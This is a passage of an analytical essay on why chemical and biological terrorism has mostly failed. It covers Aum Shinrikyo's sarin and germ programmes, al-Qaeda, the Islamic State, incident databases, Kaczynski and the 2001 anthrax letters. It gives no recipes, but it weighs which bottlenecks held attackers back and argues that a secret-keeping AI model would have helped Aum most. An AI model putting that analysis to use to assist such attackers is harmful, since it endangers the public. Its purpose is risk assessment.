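Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's chemists could make sarin in a laboratory but that the sect never got factory-scale production to work. After a newspaper reported on New Year's Day 1995 that investigators had found traces of sarin near one of its compounds, the sect destroyed its modest stocks. In March its leaders learned that police were about to raid them and decided to strike first. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, describes the sarin used in Tokyo as hastily produced.

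Aum members released sarin on several Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour of 20 March 1995. The Strategist reports that more than 5,000 people were admitted to hospital, and Danzig and colleagues report that 6,000 were treated. Relatively few had serious injuries.

Sources give 12, 13 or 14 deaths in Tokyo, depending on when they were written and which victims they count. The criminal trials dealt with 12 deaths. The authorities recognised a thirteenth victim when they later compensated people whom the sect had harmed. The fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, lived for 25 years with severe brain damage and died in March 2020. Even in the same year, 2018, Leitenberg gave a dozen deaths and The Strategist gave 13. The toll at Matsumoto also rose, from seven to eight, when Kono's wife, Sumiko, died in 2008 without having recovered. Older totals for the two attacks together, such as the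 20 in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), are therefore slightly low.

### Material, skill, management, secrecy and haste

The causes of failure fall into five kinds, and they affected the two programmes differently.

| Kind of failure | Biological programme | Chemical programme |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Probably never had a dangerous organism | Little difficulty |
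| Hands-on skill | Lead scientist had trained in another field | Enough for a laboratory but not for a factory |
| Management | Leaders exaggerated progress and ignored failed tests | Ambitions far beyond what the sect could produce |
| Secrecy | Limited both the choice of suppliers and the use of outside experts | Limited the use of outside experts |
| Haste | Mass production before anyone had shown that the material was dangerous | A rushed attack ahead of a police raid |

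Analysts disagree about which of the five mattered most in the biological programme. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau 2001) treats getting a dangerous organism as a major hurdle, and Bleek calls it probably the greatest one for any group, which would make the failure one of access. Danzig and colleagues put more weight on skill. They argue that the sect had plenty of money, information and most materials, but that its trusted insiders lacked practical experience.

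The two views are closer than they look, because Aum lacked access to dangerous material partly because of its own secrecy and lack of competence. It avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that investigators would later trace a purchase. It then began mass production without establishing that its material was dangerous. An organisation with better practical judgement would have discovered that it wasn't and stopped, or at least would not have spent months releasing it around Tokyo.

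Secrecy did further damage inside the sect. Danzig and colleagues found that the leaders relied on people they trusted and would not bring in outside experts, so nobody could offer a second opinion. The leaders also assigned work more by religious rank than by skill. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then viruses, but Aum was trying to grow bacteria.

The sect's structure also had advantages. Its senior members worked on the weapons themselves and even drove the trucks, so the leaders could move quickly and few people knew the whole plan. But according to Global Security Newswire's report on the Danzig study, the same people competed for Asahara's favour and often embellished the progress of their own projects. Asahara therefore got his information from those with the strongest motive to mislead him. Most groups that want to keep a secret have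 this problem to some degree. It was severe in Aum because Asahara was supposed to be holy and the inner circle had already killed one member who wanted to leave.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development*, by Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), reaches a similar conclusion about the rest of the sect's engineering. It attributes the failures to unchecked fantasy, restrictions imposed by the sect's own ideology, and capricious leadership. These are weaknesses in organisation rather than gaps in technical knowledge. Organisation is a form of competence that a group can lack even when its members are very able.

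Rosenau lists freedom from the authorities' scrutiny among Aum's advantages, while Danzig's team found that police action repeatedly disrupted the weapons work. Both are right. Danzig and colleagues call the pursuit of the sect "remarkably lax", and before 1995 officers were mostly investigating other matters. But the leaders did not know that, and their fear made them shelve the programmes several times. Danzig called paranoia an important disruptive factor. Plot databases cannot record these interruptions, because nobody foiled a plot.

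### Why the chemistry went better than the biology

Danzig attributed the difference between Aum's biological and chemical programmes to hands-on skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said when the report came out, but in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe."

This applies the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge to chemistry and biology. A trained chemist who follows a known procedure can usually expect a known result, but living organisms are less predictable. Bleek agrees that the case highlights the importance of tacit knowledge in biological work, somewhat in contrast to chemical work.

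The contrast is plausible and fits what Kenney found about manuals and practice, but one organisation's experience is weak support for it. Aum's leading chemist had done graduate work in chemistry, whereas its leading biologist had specialised in the wrong kind of organism. If the sect had recruited a bacteriologist and a physicist instead, people might now cite it as proof that chemistry is the hard part. The two programmes also differed in access. According to the Danzig study, Aum could buy what it needed for the chemical work on the open market, while the biological programme probably never had a dangerous organism to work with. Even a very skilled team would have produced something harmless from harmless material, so the biological attacks were not much of a test of Aum's practical skill.

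Danzig's phrase "appropriately trained" also matters because he was comparing a trained chemist with a biologist from a neighbouring field, and neither was a novice. Aum's chemists succeeded in the laboratory, but the recipe wasn't enough to make the factory work. Running a large plant takes engineers, maintenance and people who will admit that something is broken. Aum could recruit engineers, but the way it was run discouraged people from admitting faults.

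### Three ways to read the case

*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a 2002 survey of the literature, lists Aum among the evidence used both by writers who discount the threat of chemical and biological terrorism and by those who take it seriously.

The first reading is that such weapons are very hard to make and use, even for a rich group. Rosenau draws this conclusion from Aum's biological programme, which failed despite money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. On this reading, a handful of people with fewer resources should find it harder still. Bleek adds that the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own. If Aum had obtained a dangerous organism, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and its crude release methods would have made few other people ill.

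Suppose an attack has four stages, getting the material, producing the weapon, staying safe and releasing it, and a group has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding at each. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. Solving one stage raises this only to 1 in 1,000, while raising every stage to a 1 in 2 chance raises it to 1 in 16. No single constraint holds such a group back, so a stolen document or one lucky purchase would help it little, but something that improved its work at every stage could help it a lot. Better judgement might have done this for Aum, because poor judgement contributed to its problems at several stages.

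The second reading is that Aum was learning and ran out of time. The Strategist claims that with "only a little more time or luck" Aum could have killed tens of thousands of people. Nakagawa told the Danzig team that a few more years would have been enough for the chemical programme. Bleek stresses the sect's persistence and warns that failed attacks may be a sign of more effective ones to come. The think tank CNAS, which published the Danzig report, made a related point when announcing it (CNAS 2011). It drew a comparison to Russian roulette, because most groups with bizarre plans turn out to be harmless but a few are dangerous.

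Aum learned hardly anything in biology, where it made much the same basic mistake in 1990 and 1993 despite changing organisms. In chemistry it was fast, going from starting serious work to a lethal attack in roughly a year. Switching from biology to chemistry was a kind of learning, and an example of substitution in which the easier method was also the deadlier one. But the sect failed to move from laboratory to factory production, and killing tens of thousands of people would have required far more than a little luck. Nakagawa's estimate deserves some weight because he did the work, but it is a guess by a man who had been wrong about the sect's prospects before, and it assumes that the police would have kept leaving Aum alone.

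On the third reading, Aum had enough skill to cause far more harm but wasted it. Steven Bucci, a former army officer, argues in the Security Debrief commentary *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011) that the sect would have done far more damage had it been less crazy, and that luck and its strange internal dynamics saved people. Bleek is more measured but thinks bungling contributed as much to Aum's struggles as the difficulty of the task did, so a later group might do better.

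Rosenau accepts much of this diagnosis but draws a more reassuring conclusion. He argues that the groups most attracted to mass-casualty biological weapons are cult-like, and that a paranoid, fantasy-prone atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. Amodei similarly suggests that individuals seldom have both the ability and the wish to cause a plague. Aum illustrates one reason why the two may conflict, since the belief that made its leaders want an apocalypse also made them poor judges of whether their weapons worked. But the group's beliefs also brought in money and unpaid labour, and kept members working through three years of failure, when a more sensible group would have given up or switched to guns.

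The same leader ran the biological and chemical programmes, with the same money, secrecy and habit of flattery, but only the chemical programme killed anyone. Bad management therefore can't be the whole explanation for the biological failure, and the science, the scientist or the material must also have been different. The third reading fits the chemical programme better, because the sect could already make the agent, and its failure to organise production and the rush in March 1995 limited the harm. I think the biological task was hard and the organisation ran both programmes badly. There is much less support for the idea that Aum was close to killing tens of thousands.

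American officials mostly adopted the second reading. According to Ian Reader's *Globally Aum* (2012), the attack persuaded them that future terrorism would be chemical and biological. In July 1995 the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator predicted that such attacks would probably happen again and again, and between 1998 and 2001 the government spent billions of dollars preparing for them. The weapons specialist Kyle Olson told the US Senate that Aum had made numerous mistakes and was not very competent, which alarmed him because it meant others could do the same. A few academics, including David Rapoport, thought the emphasis on such weapons was a waste of money. They were in the minority until September 2001, when al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft.

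### Which failures advice could have cured

How much would it have helped Aum to have a knowledgeable adviser who would answer any question and tell nobody? In 1990, getting one would have meant finding a scientist with no scruples.

Advice could not have supplied the missing material. It might have helped members realize sooner that what they had was harmless, but they carried on after seeing the animal tests fail in 1990, and they carried on in 1993 even though some of them reportedly knew it was harmless.

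The answer is less clear for hands-on skill. Endo's training in a neighbouring field left him short of both facts and practice. An adviser could have supplied the facts in an afternoon, but a distant adviser can't watch the work as an instructor in a camp can. Researchers have since run trials with novices to find out how far coaching can replace experience. Aum's chemists would have gained less than its biologists, at least in the laboratory, because they already knew how to do their work there.

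Poor management would have been the hardest problem to fix. An outside adviser with no rank to protect and no rival to outshine could have given Asahara a more honest account of his programmes than his lieutenants did. But he might not have asked for one, because he already blamed his failures on an American deception, and any subordinates who asked had every reason to keep a discouraging answer to themselves. An adviser inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear would have been no more honest than the lieutenants.

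Advice would have helped Aum most by easing the limits that secrecy imposed. The group went without outside experts because any outsider might have informed on it, so it relied on the scientists who happened to believe in Asahara. An AI assistant would remove much of this difficulty, just as it would spare a lone plotter the search for a coach, provided that the company running it did not intervene. It would help a secretive group with the wrong specialists more than one that already had the right ones.

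The sect rushed the Tokyo attack because the police were closing in, and no adviser could have prevented that. But it was short of time partly because it had spent much of the previous five years on work that led nowhere. If Nakagawa was right that the chemical programme needed only a few more years, advice that saved those years would have been more dangerous than advice on any single problem. However, the sect lost much of its time to problems its members could have seen for themselves.

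## Al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and the record of chemical and biological attempts

After Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, American officials expected other groups to follow. Cases from the three decades since show that few groups attempt chemical or biological attacks and that such attacks have killed few people, but there are too few cases to show much about the worst that could happen.

### How often anyone has tried

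Ouvry, a company that sells protective equipment, counted 344 chemical attacks among 201,183 terrorist events over 49 years, or about 1 in 600. It found only 36 biological attacks. Nearly half of the events involved explosives, and about a third involved guns.

A count of attacks leaves out plots that never became attacks. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced a START database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents that includes them, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors. It covers 517 events from 1990 to 2017, and *Breaking taboos*, an article on why insurgents pursue these weapons, counts 224 actual uses. Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014), in *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*, explain that a group qualifies even if its members only discussed getting such a weapon.

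*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the successor to POICN, which contains 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and Binder could confirm that the agent itself killed someone in 65 of them. The attacks killed at least 546 people in 35 years, or about 16 a year. More than four-fifths were chemical, and 28 were biological.

The older biological cases on record did even less harm. Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, last revised in 2001, examined 269 alleged cases from the twentieth century and confirmed 180, of which 137 were threats or hoaxes. Terrorists were responsible for 27 of the confirmed cases, and in five of these they used or tried to use a biological agent. Only one of the five is known to have hurt anyone. In that case, in 1984, members of the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, made 751 people ill, none of whom died.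 According to Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, they wanted to keep local people from voting, and gave up when they saw that the plan would not change the election.

A later count, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, covers 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014. Only one, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed anyone.

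| Count | Cases | Used or tried to use | Confirmed to have killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carus: terrorists, biological, 1900–2000 | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*: terrorists, biological, 1972–2014 | 42 | Not given | 1 |
| Binder: mainly ideological attackers, all CBRN types, 1990–2024 | 593 | 284 | 65 |

Even the 284 attacks are a smaller sample than they seem, because a few organisations carried out many of them. Binder traces the three main peaks to Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017, so one leader's decision can look like a worldwide trend. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found 32 chemical incidents in 2016 but only three to five a year in 2020 and 2021, after the Islamic State had lost its main cities. Carus saw cases rise during the 1990s and thought it increasingly likely that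 some group would become able to cause massive casualties with biological agents, but no group has done so in the 25 years since.

### How skilled the attackers were

Binder concludes that the people who pursue these weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, but the evidence is patchy. A companion database describes 541 individuals, but their education is known in only 148 cases. Of those, 105 had at least some university education and 54 had done postgraduate study. These 148 are probably not typical, since a reporter is more likely to mention that a suspect has a chemistry degree than that he has none.

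The same database lists twelve individuals who, acting from criminal rather than political motives, each killed at least five people with such agents, 203 in total. Only one is known to have had an advanced education. On average they killed about 17 people each, more than Aum's scientists killed in Tokyo. Killing several people with poison therefore does not require much skill. If a lack of skill has protected the public, it has done so mainly by preventing far larger attacks.

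### Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, 1999 to 2001

Al-Qaeda wanted larger attacks. In 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. His organisation had a sanctuary in Afghanistan, where the Taliban government left it alone, but it had hardly any scientists.

*Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009), by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna for the Combating Terrorism Center, describes what al-Qaeda did next, using captured documents and interviews with intelligence officers. The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, had been reading Western books and journals about biological weapons. In an email that April, he wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept expressing alarm about them. He also wrote that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest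 way." Al-Qaeda had plenty of explicit knowledge, or at least knew where to find it, but its leaders had already decided that they needed a specialist.

Al-Qaeda hired two men to work on biological weapons. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate, travelled to Europe and wrote back that he had failed to get the biological material he wanted and was short of money. Al-Zawahiri was dissatisfied and dismissed him in 2000. Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied group in Southeast Asia, then supplied Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree from a California university. Leitenberg describes Sufaat's experience as routine medical testing and considers him unqualified for the work.

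Sufaat worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion in October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He moved to Indonesia and tried to recruit someone at a microbiology institute, but the person refused to help. Malaysian police arrested him that December.

Accounts conflict on how far al-Qaeda's biological work had got. Leitenberg says that al-Qaeda never had a dangerous organism. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, says that Rauf and Sufaat did obtain one and that only the invasion stopped them. Rauf's letters support Leitenberg for the period before 2000. Harmouch mentions that Sufaat later briefed al-Qaeda's leaders on work he described as successful, but Sufaat had the same reason to exaggerate as Asahara's lieutenants in Aum.

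In 2005 a presidential commission on American intelligence seemed to support both sides. CBS News reported the commission's finding that al-Qaeda's programme was extensive, well organised and further along than the United States had realised, but had not produced a functioning weapon. The commission's summary, which OnTheIssues reprints, also says that intelligence agencies had been right to think al-Qaeda had little ability to inflict mass casualties. Pita and Gunaratna trace the finding about the programme's progress to Rauf's letters, which mostly record what he could not get.

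By the time the invasion ended the programme, al-Qaeda had worked on it for more than two years without serious interference and had not produced a weapon. The group lacked both a dangerous organism and anyone well qualified to work with one. These gaps were connected, much as they had been in Aum, because a better specialist might have found an organism or at least known sooner that the plan was hopeless.

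The budget also raises doubts about intent. According to Harmouch, al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, so it could find large sums for a weapon it badly wanted. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the September 11 attacks cost $400,000 to $500,000, at least a hundred times the biological programme's starting budget. Those attacks killed more than five times as many people as all the CBRN attacks in Binder's database. Al-Qaeda's leaders may have sincerely wanted a biological weapon, but they put most of their effort into a plan they could find the right people for.

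### Insurgents in Iraq and the Islamic State

After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, insurgents there could get chemicals and had the support of former officials and businessmen. Leitenberg describes one network, separate from al-Qaeda, that hired two local chemists in turn to make chemical weapons. Sympathetic businessmen bought the supplies, and some of the supplies were suitable, but both chemists were incompetent and neither produced a usable weapon. American-led investigators broke up the network in 2004, but by then it had already failed for lack of skill.

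Al-Qaeda in Iraq tried something simpler in 2006 and 2007, adding an industrial chemical to its bombs. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, said that the blasts were killing people but the chemical was killing no one, according to a 2026 article by the journalist Peter Bergen for the Combating Terrorism Center. The chemical therefore added little except fear. American forces killed or captured many of the bombers, and the attacks stopped.

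The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, had far greater resources than any group before it. Bergen notes that it had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City. It held Mosul, a large city with a university, from June 2014 to July 2017. In 2015 it made a chemical warfare agent. According to Leitenberg, no non-state group had done so since Aum, about 22 years earlier.

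Leitenberg describes the Islamic State's production of chemical weapons as slow and small-scale, their quality as low and their use as sporadic. Private analysts counted 76 alleged chemical attacks by October 2017, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria, but international inspectors confirmed only a handful of those involving the most serious agent. The total may be too high, because both the Islamic State and the Syrian government had reasons to exaggerate. Leitenberg found very few casualties and no reported deaths, although Iraqi officials had blamed one attack for a child's death in the town of Taza in March 2016.

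Governments and newspapers often reported that the Islamic State had a team of highly trained experts. Leitenberg calls these reports muddled or spurious and thinks that a single French national was responsible for the work, perhaps with a few veterans of Saddam Hussein's programme. If so, the Islamic State is better evidence of what a group can do with territory and money than of what it can do with trained staff. Aum had a much smaller income and no territory, but it had properly trained chemists, and its sarin attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo killed 22 people.

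This comparison suggests that skilled people matter more than land or money, but it is weak evidence because Aum attacked unsuspecting civilians, while the Islamic State used its chemical weapons in combat. *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021), a master's thesis that compares the same two groups, concludes that a safe haven and a willingness to change technical approach make a chemical programme more likely. A group with a safe haven may be more likely to start a programme without being any better at running it.

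Military pressure also held the Islamic State back. In early 2016, American forces captured a man they described as a leader of its chemical programme, and the group lost Mosul the following year. It had threatened sustained chemical attacks in defence of the city but never carried them out. By then it had been killing people by other means for years. The gunmen and bombers it sent to Paris in November 2015 killed 130 people in one night.

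### Why most groups stay with guns and bombs

Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. Someone who wants a high death toll and can buy a rifle has little reason to spend years trying to make a chemical weapon.

Lucey reviews two explanations for why so few groups pursue such weapons. Jonathan Tucker, who edited a collection of case studies on the subject, found that terrorists are conservative about methods and innovate only when they have to. James Forest divides the obstacles into practical and strategic ones. The practical obstacles are cost, complexity and the need for experts, which are matters of access and competence. Strategic obstacles, such as fear of international retaliation, affect whether leaders are willing to pursue such a weapon.

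Abandoned plots offer some evidence about which kind matters more. Binder found 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves gave up, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple, for example, moved from a poison to a bomb in 2016. The Sydney plotters had planned a chemical attack before they built the bomb for the airliner, and returned to that plan afterwards. These people intended to use an unconventional weapon and seem to have dropped the idea for practical reasons. Binder suspects that other conventional attackers considered such weapons and gave up without leaving a trace, so the true number may be much higher.

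Al-Qaeda's leaders do not fit this pattern, according to Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on the group's pursuit of these weapons. His *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) argues that they chose a weapon for the target they wanted to destroy, however hard it was to get. In his account, al-Zawahiri cancelled a planned chemical attack on the New York subway to wait for "something better". Mowatt-Larssen thinks al-Qaeda could have carried out a small attack with a crude weapon if it had wanted to. On this view, the leaders lacked the skill for the only kind of attack they wanted. But nobody knows whether the subway attack would have worked, and al-Zawahiri may have had other reasons to call it off.

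### What the thin record means

Sceptics think governments greatly exaggerated the danger. Zanders argued in 1999 that officials could not measure what terrorists were able to do, so they measured their own society's weak points and treated every conceivable attack as a likely one. Leitenberg similarly complains that American exercises and risk assessments from 1998 onwards were based on the assumption that terrorists would have a high-quality biological weapon, with no analysis of who could have made it. In June 2003 the US government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years, but no such attack occurred.

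Harmouch replies that al-Qaeda failed because the United States and its allies worked relentlessly to stop it, not because it lacked ambition or even technical ability. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, likewise gives American intelligence most of the credit for the absence of attacks. Mowatt-Larssen considers disruption a likely explanation but allows for others, including that the leaders' threats were bluster. Bin Laden claimed in November 2001 to have chemical and nuclear weapons, but the claim was baseless, according to another Combating Terrorism Center article.

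The two sides also disagree about particular cases. Harmouch describes a 2004 plot in Jordan as a mass-casualty chemical attack that nearly took place, involving 20 tons of industrial toxins. Leitenberg obtained a list from Jordanian agencies of the chemicals on the plotters' trucks, which showed a very large quantity of explosives and very little poison. If the list is accurate, the police stopped a serious bombing, and the plot should not count as evidence of skill with chemical weapons.

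Disruption explains al-Qaeda's failure after 2001 better than its failure before. Police and soldiers scattered its staff, but the programme had already failed to produce a weapon while it was undisturbed. The Islamic State also had time to work in Mosul, though under growing attack, and achieved little.

Harmouch's argument can be tested further because she believes the pressure has eased. American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, the United Nations reported up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps there in 2024, and American officials admit they can see less than they used to. If disruption had been the main obstacle, attempts should have started to rise. In Binder's data, which run to June 2024, no year since 2017 has had more than ten events, and every attack since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. But three years may be too short a time, and public records would not include an undiscovered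 laboratory. Mowatt-Larssen warned against treating an absence of information as an absence of threat.

Al-Qaeda's recent publications suggest that its leaders still want such weapons and know they still lack specialists. In 2022, more than 20 years after al-Zawahiri's email, the group released a book by a late deputy leader that, according to Harmouch, urges jihadists to pay for weapons research and work with scientists.

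Both sides could agree that attacks have been rare and feeble but still disagree about how much to worry, because one success might kill more people than all past attacks combined. If the chance of a biological attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, more than 60 times the average in Binder's record. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year, below that average.

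The historical record cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. Thirty-five years without such an attack would be about 97% likely at the higher rate and almost certain at the lower one. Statistically, those years rule out only an annual chance above about 8%. A narrower estimate has to rely on judgements about how hard the task is and who might attempt it.

Those judgements can also go out of date. Bergen thinks officials exaggerated the threat after 2001 and that the difficulty of making such weapons limited terrorists to crude ones. But he expects AI and synthetic biology to reduce that difficulty, and he notes that many terrorists have been well educated, often in engineering.

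## Two skilled individuals: Theodore Kaczynski and the 2001 anthrax letters

Bergen notes that many terrorists are well educated, so a sufficiently able person working alone might escape the limits that held back Aum and al-Qaeda. Two American cases come close to testing this. Theodore Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician, attacked people with bombs for 17 years and killed three. According to the FBI, Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who specialised in anthrax, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. Even if the FBI is right, the two men together killed eight people, less than a tenth as many as the lorry attack in Nice.

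### Kaczynski's slow progress

Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics and became an assistant professor at Berkeley at 25. He resigned two years later and from 1971 lived in a one-room cabin in Montana. He believed modern technology was destroying human freedom. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, mostly aimed at people connected with universities, airlines and computing. The bombs killed three people and injured 23.

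Kaczynski was a talented mathematician, but that did not make him good at building weapons, a skill he had to teach himself. None of his first ten bombs killed anyone, and the first death came in December 1985, more than seven years after he began. In a journal that prosecutors later quoted, he complained that he could not seem to make a lethal bomb. He had the intent and the materials, and the police had no idea who he was, so a lack of technical skill was probably his main limitation in those years.

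All three of Kaczynski's fatal bombs were among the last six of his 16. If the fatal bombs had been distributed at random, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 28. He had probably learned from experience, although luck and the choice of victim also affected the results.

Kaczynski's secrecy and patience were much stronger than his technical skill. He had no accomplices who could inform on him, and after a witness saw him in Salt Lake City in 1987, he stopped attacking for six years. Most of the lone actors in Schuurman and colleagues' sample took no steps to keep their plots secret. Amodei cites Kaczynski to show how hard it is to catch intelligent and capable attackers. His intelligence surely helped, but a less intelligent recluse who attacked strangers at long intervals might also have been hard to find.

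Kaczynski was caught because he wanted people to read his ideas. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his 35,000-word essay against technology. The *Washington Post* printed it that September, his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski the following April. Like many less skilled lone actors, he had told his family about his beliefs but not his attacks.

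His aims also limited the number of deaths. In 1979 he attempted mass murder with a bomb aboard an airliner. The bomb went off, but the attack failed for technical reasons and the plane landed safely. In a 1995 letter to the *New York Times*, he wrote that he was glad it had failed, because innocent passengers would have died. He was seeking publicity and may not have been sincere, but he aimed his later bombs at individuals. He was a more capable bomber by then, yet he does not seem to have wanted to attempt mass murder again.

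### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes containing anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), 22 people fell ill and five of them died. Another 31 tested positive for exposure, and about 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution. The contamination closed one mail-sorting centre for more than two years and another for more than three.

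The letters killed a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, but no one named on the recovered envelopes. The sender wrote in the letters to the senators that they contained anthrax, and in those to the media told the reader to take penicillin. Someone trying to kill as many people as possible would have had little reason to include a warning, so the death toll is weak evidence of how many people the sender could have killed.

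The FBI and postal inspectors spent seven years on the case and looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects. For a time they publicly focused on Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, whom they later cleared. In 2007 they concluded that the spores descended from a single flask at that laboratory, which Ivins had created and maintained. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he took an overdose, and he died on 29 July 2008. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and declared that Ivins had acted alone.

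The case against him was largely circumstantial. Investigators pointed to his expertise, unexplained nights alone in the laboratory before the mailings, misleading samples he had given them, and a history of mental illness and threats. They suggested that his motive was fear that the anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on for more than 20 years would end. The attacks revived the programme. If that was the motive, the sender needed to cause alarm, not mass casualties.

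### How far the science supports the FBI

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Academies to review its scientific methods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask as the source, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had stated. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory. The committee did not review the rest of the criminal evidence and took no view on Ivins's guilt.

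In GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), auditors working for the US Congress found that the FBI had not fully understood how such mutations arise and had not measured the uncertainty in its results. They took no position on who was responsible. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to find out whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but nobody carried them out.

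People who knew the field also disagreed about whether Ivins had the necessary skill. PBS reported that three scientists thought the material was far beyond his capabilities. They based this view on chemicals that other experts thought might be meaningless contaminants. CBS News' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) reports that many of his former co-workers were among those debating whether he could have done it.

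The dispute about skill affects the case against him. The Department of Justice ruled out everyone else with access to the flask, partly because it judged that some of them lacked the ability to prepare the material. But the National Research Council found no scientific basis for estimating what skills the work required. If it took less skill than investigators assumed, lack of ability was a poor reason to rule someone out. Investigators also relied on alibis, interviews and laboratory records, so their conclusion may still be right.

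### Skill and access in the same person

Ivins had worked at the laboratory since 1980, so by 2001 he had had access to dangerous material, and increasing skill in handling it, for about two decades. Neither changed suddenly that year. If he did send the letters, and the Justice Department is right that his motive changed, then intent was the factor that had been missing.

His case cannot show whether skill or access matters more, because he acquired them together. Laboratories give people dangerous material because they are trained to work with it, and working with it trains them further. Separating the two would require comparing skilled people who lack material with unskilled people who have it. Al-Qaeda's microbiologist Rauf had the skill but not the material, but his failure is weak evidence because he is only one person and was also short of money.

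Some people at Fort Detrick probably had access but little skill. ProPublica and its partners obtained two government reports from 2002, which described security so lax that any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have taken material from the laboratory. New employees sometimes started work with dangerous organisms before anyone had checked their backgrounds, and the personnel database omitted 213 employees while listing 80 who had left. The FBI ruled out as many as 419 people who might have had access to the flask or to spores that Ivins had shared. If one of these people sent the letters, the attack could show what someone with access and modest skill can do. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much skill such an attack requires, whoever was responsible.

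### What 10,000 doctorates a year can show

The number of trained biologists seems to support Amodei's suggestion that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, adds that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon.

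But attacks by biologists would be rare even if a doctorate had no effect on motive, because few people of any kind plan a mass killing. PIRUS-Plots contains 674 mass-casualty plots over 32 years, or about 21 a year. In a country averaging roughly 290 million people, that is about one plot per 14 million people each year. If 10,000 people had earned these doctorates every year from 2001 to 2025, they would together have lived about 3.25 million years since graduating. At the national rate, they would have produced about a quarter of one plot involving any type of weapon.

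PIRUS-Plots leaves out killings over personal grievances, so the true figure should be higher. START's broader count has nearly 1,000 incidents a year, and nearly half of the perpetrators meant to kill or injure at least four people. That rate implies about five plots by these biologists over the whole period, though the rate is probably too high for biologists because the count includes school attacks by teenagers. In Ouvry's data, about 1 in 5,600 terrorist events was a biological attack. Even if biologists were a hundred times as likely as other attackers to choose a biological weapon, five plots would give less than a one in ten chance of at least one biological attack.

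These rough calculations leave out biologists who graduated before 2001. Including them might double or triple the totals, but the expected number of biological attacks would still be well below one. The rarity of such attacks is therefore no evidence that biologists are less inclined to kill than anyone else, though it does make it unlikely that they are far more inclined to.

### Screening, detection and difficulty

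The same calculation makes it hard to tell how much other obstacles matter. If hardly any biologists want to attack, attacks would be rare whether or not screening, police work and technical difficulty stopped the few who do, so each obstacle has to be judged on other evidence.

Screening was weak before 2001. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later reviewed Ivins's medical records with a court's permission. According to CBS News, the panel concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance, and so from access to anthrax, if the army had known about it. The panel was not fully independent, because its chairman had worked as an FBI consultant on the case (ABC News, 2011), and it reviewed the records after the FBI had already named Ivins as the killer.

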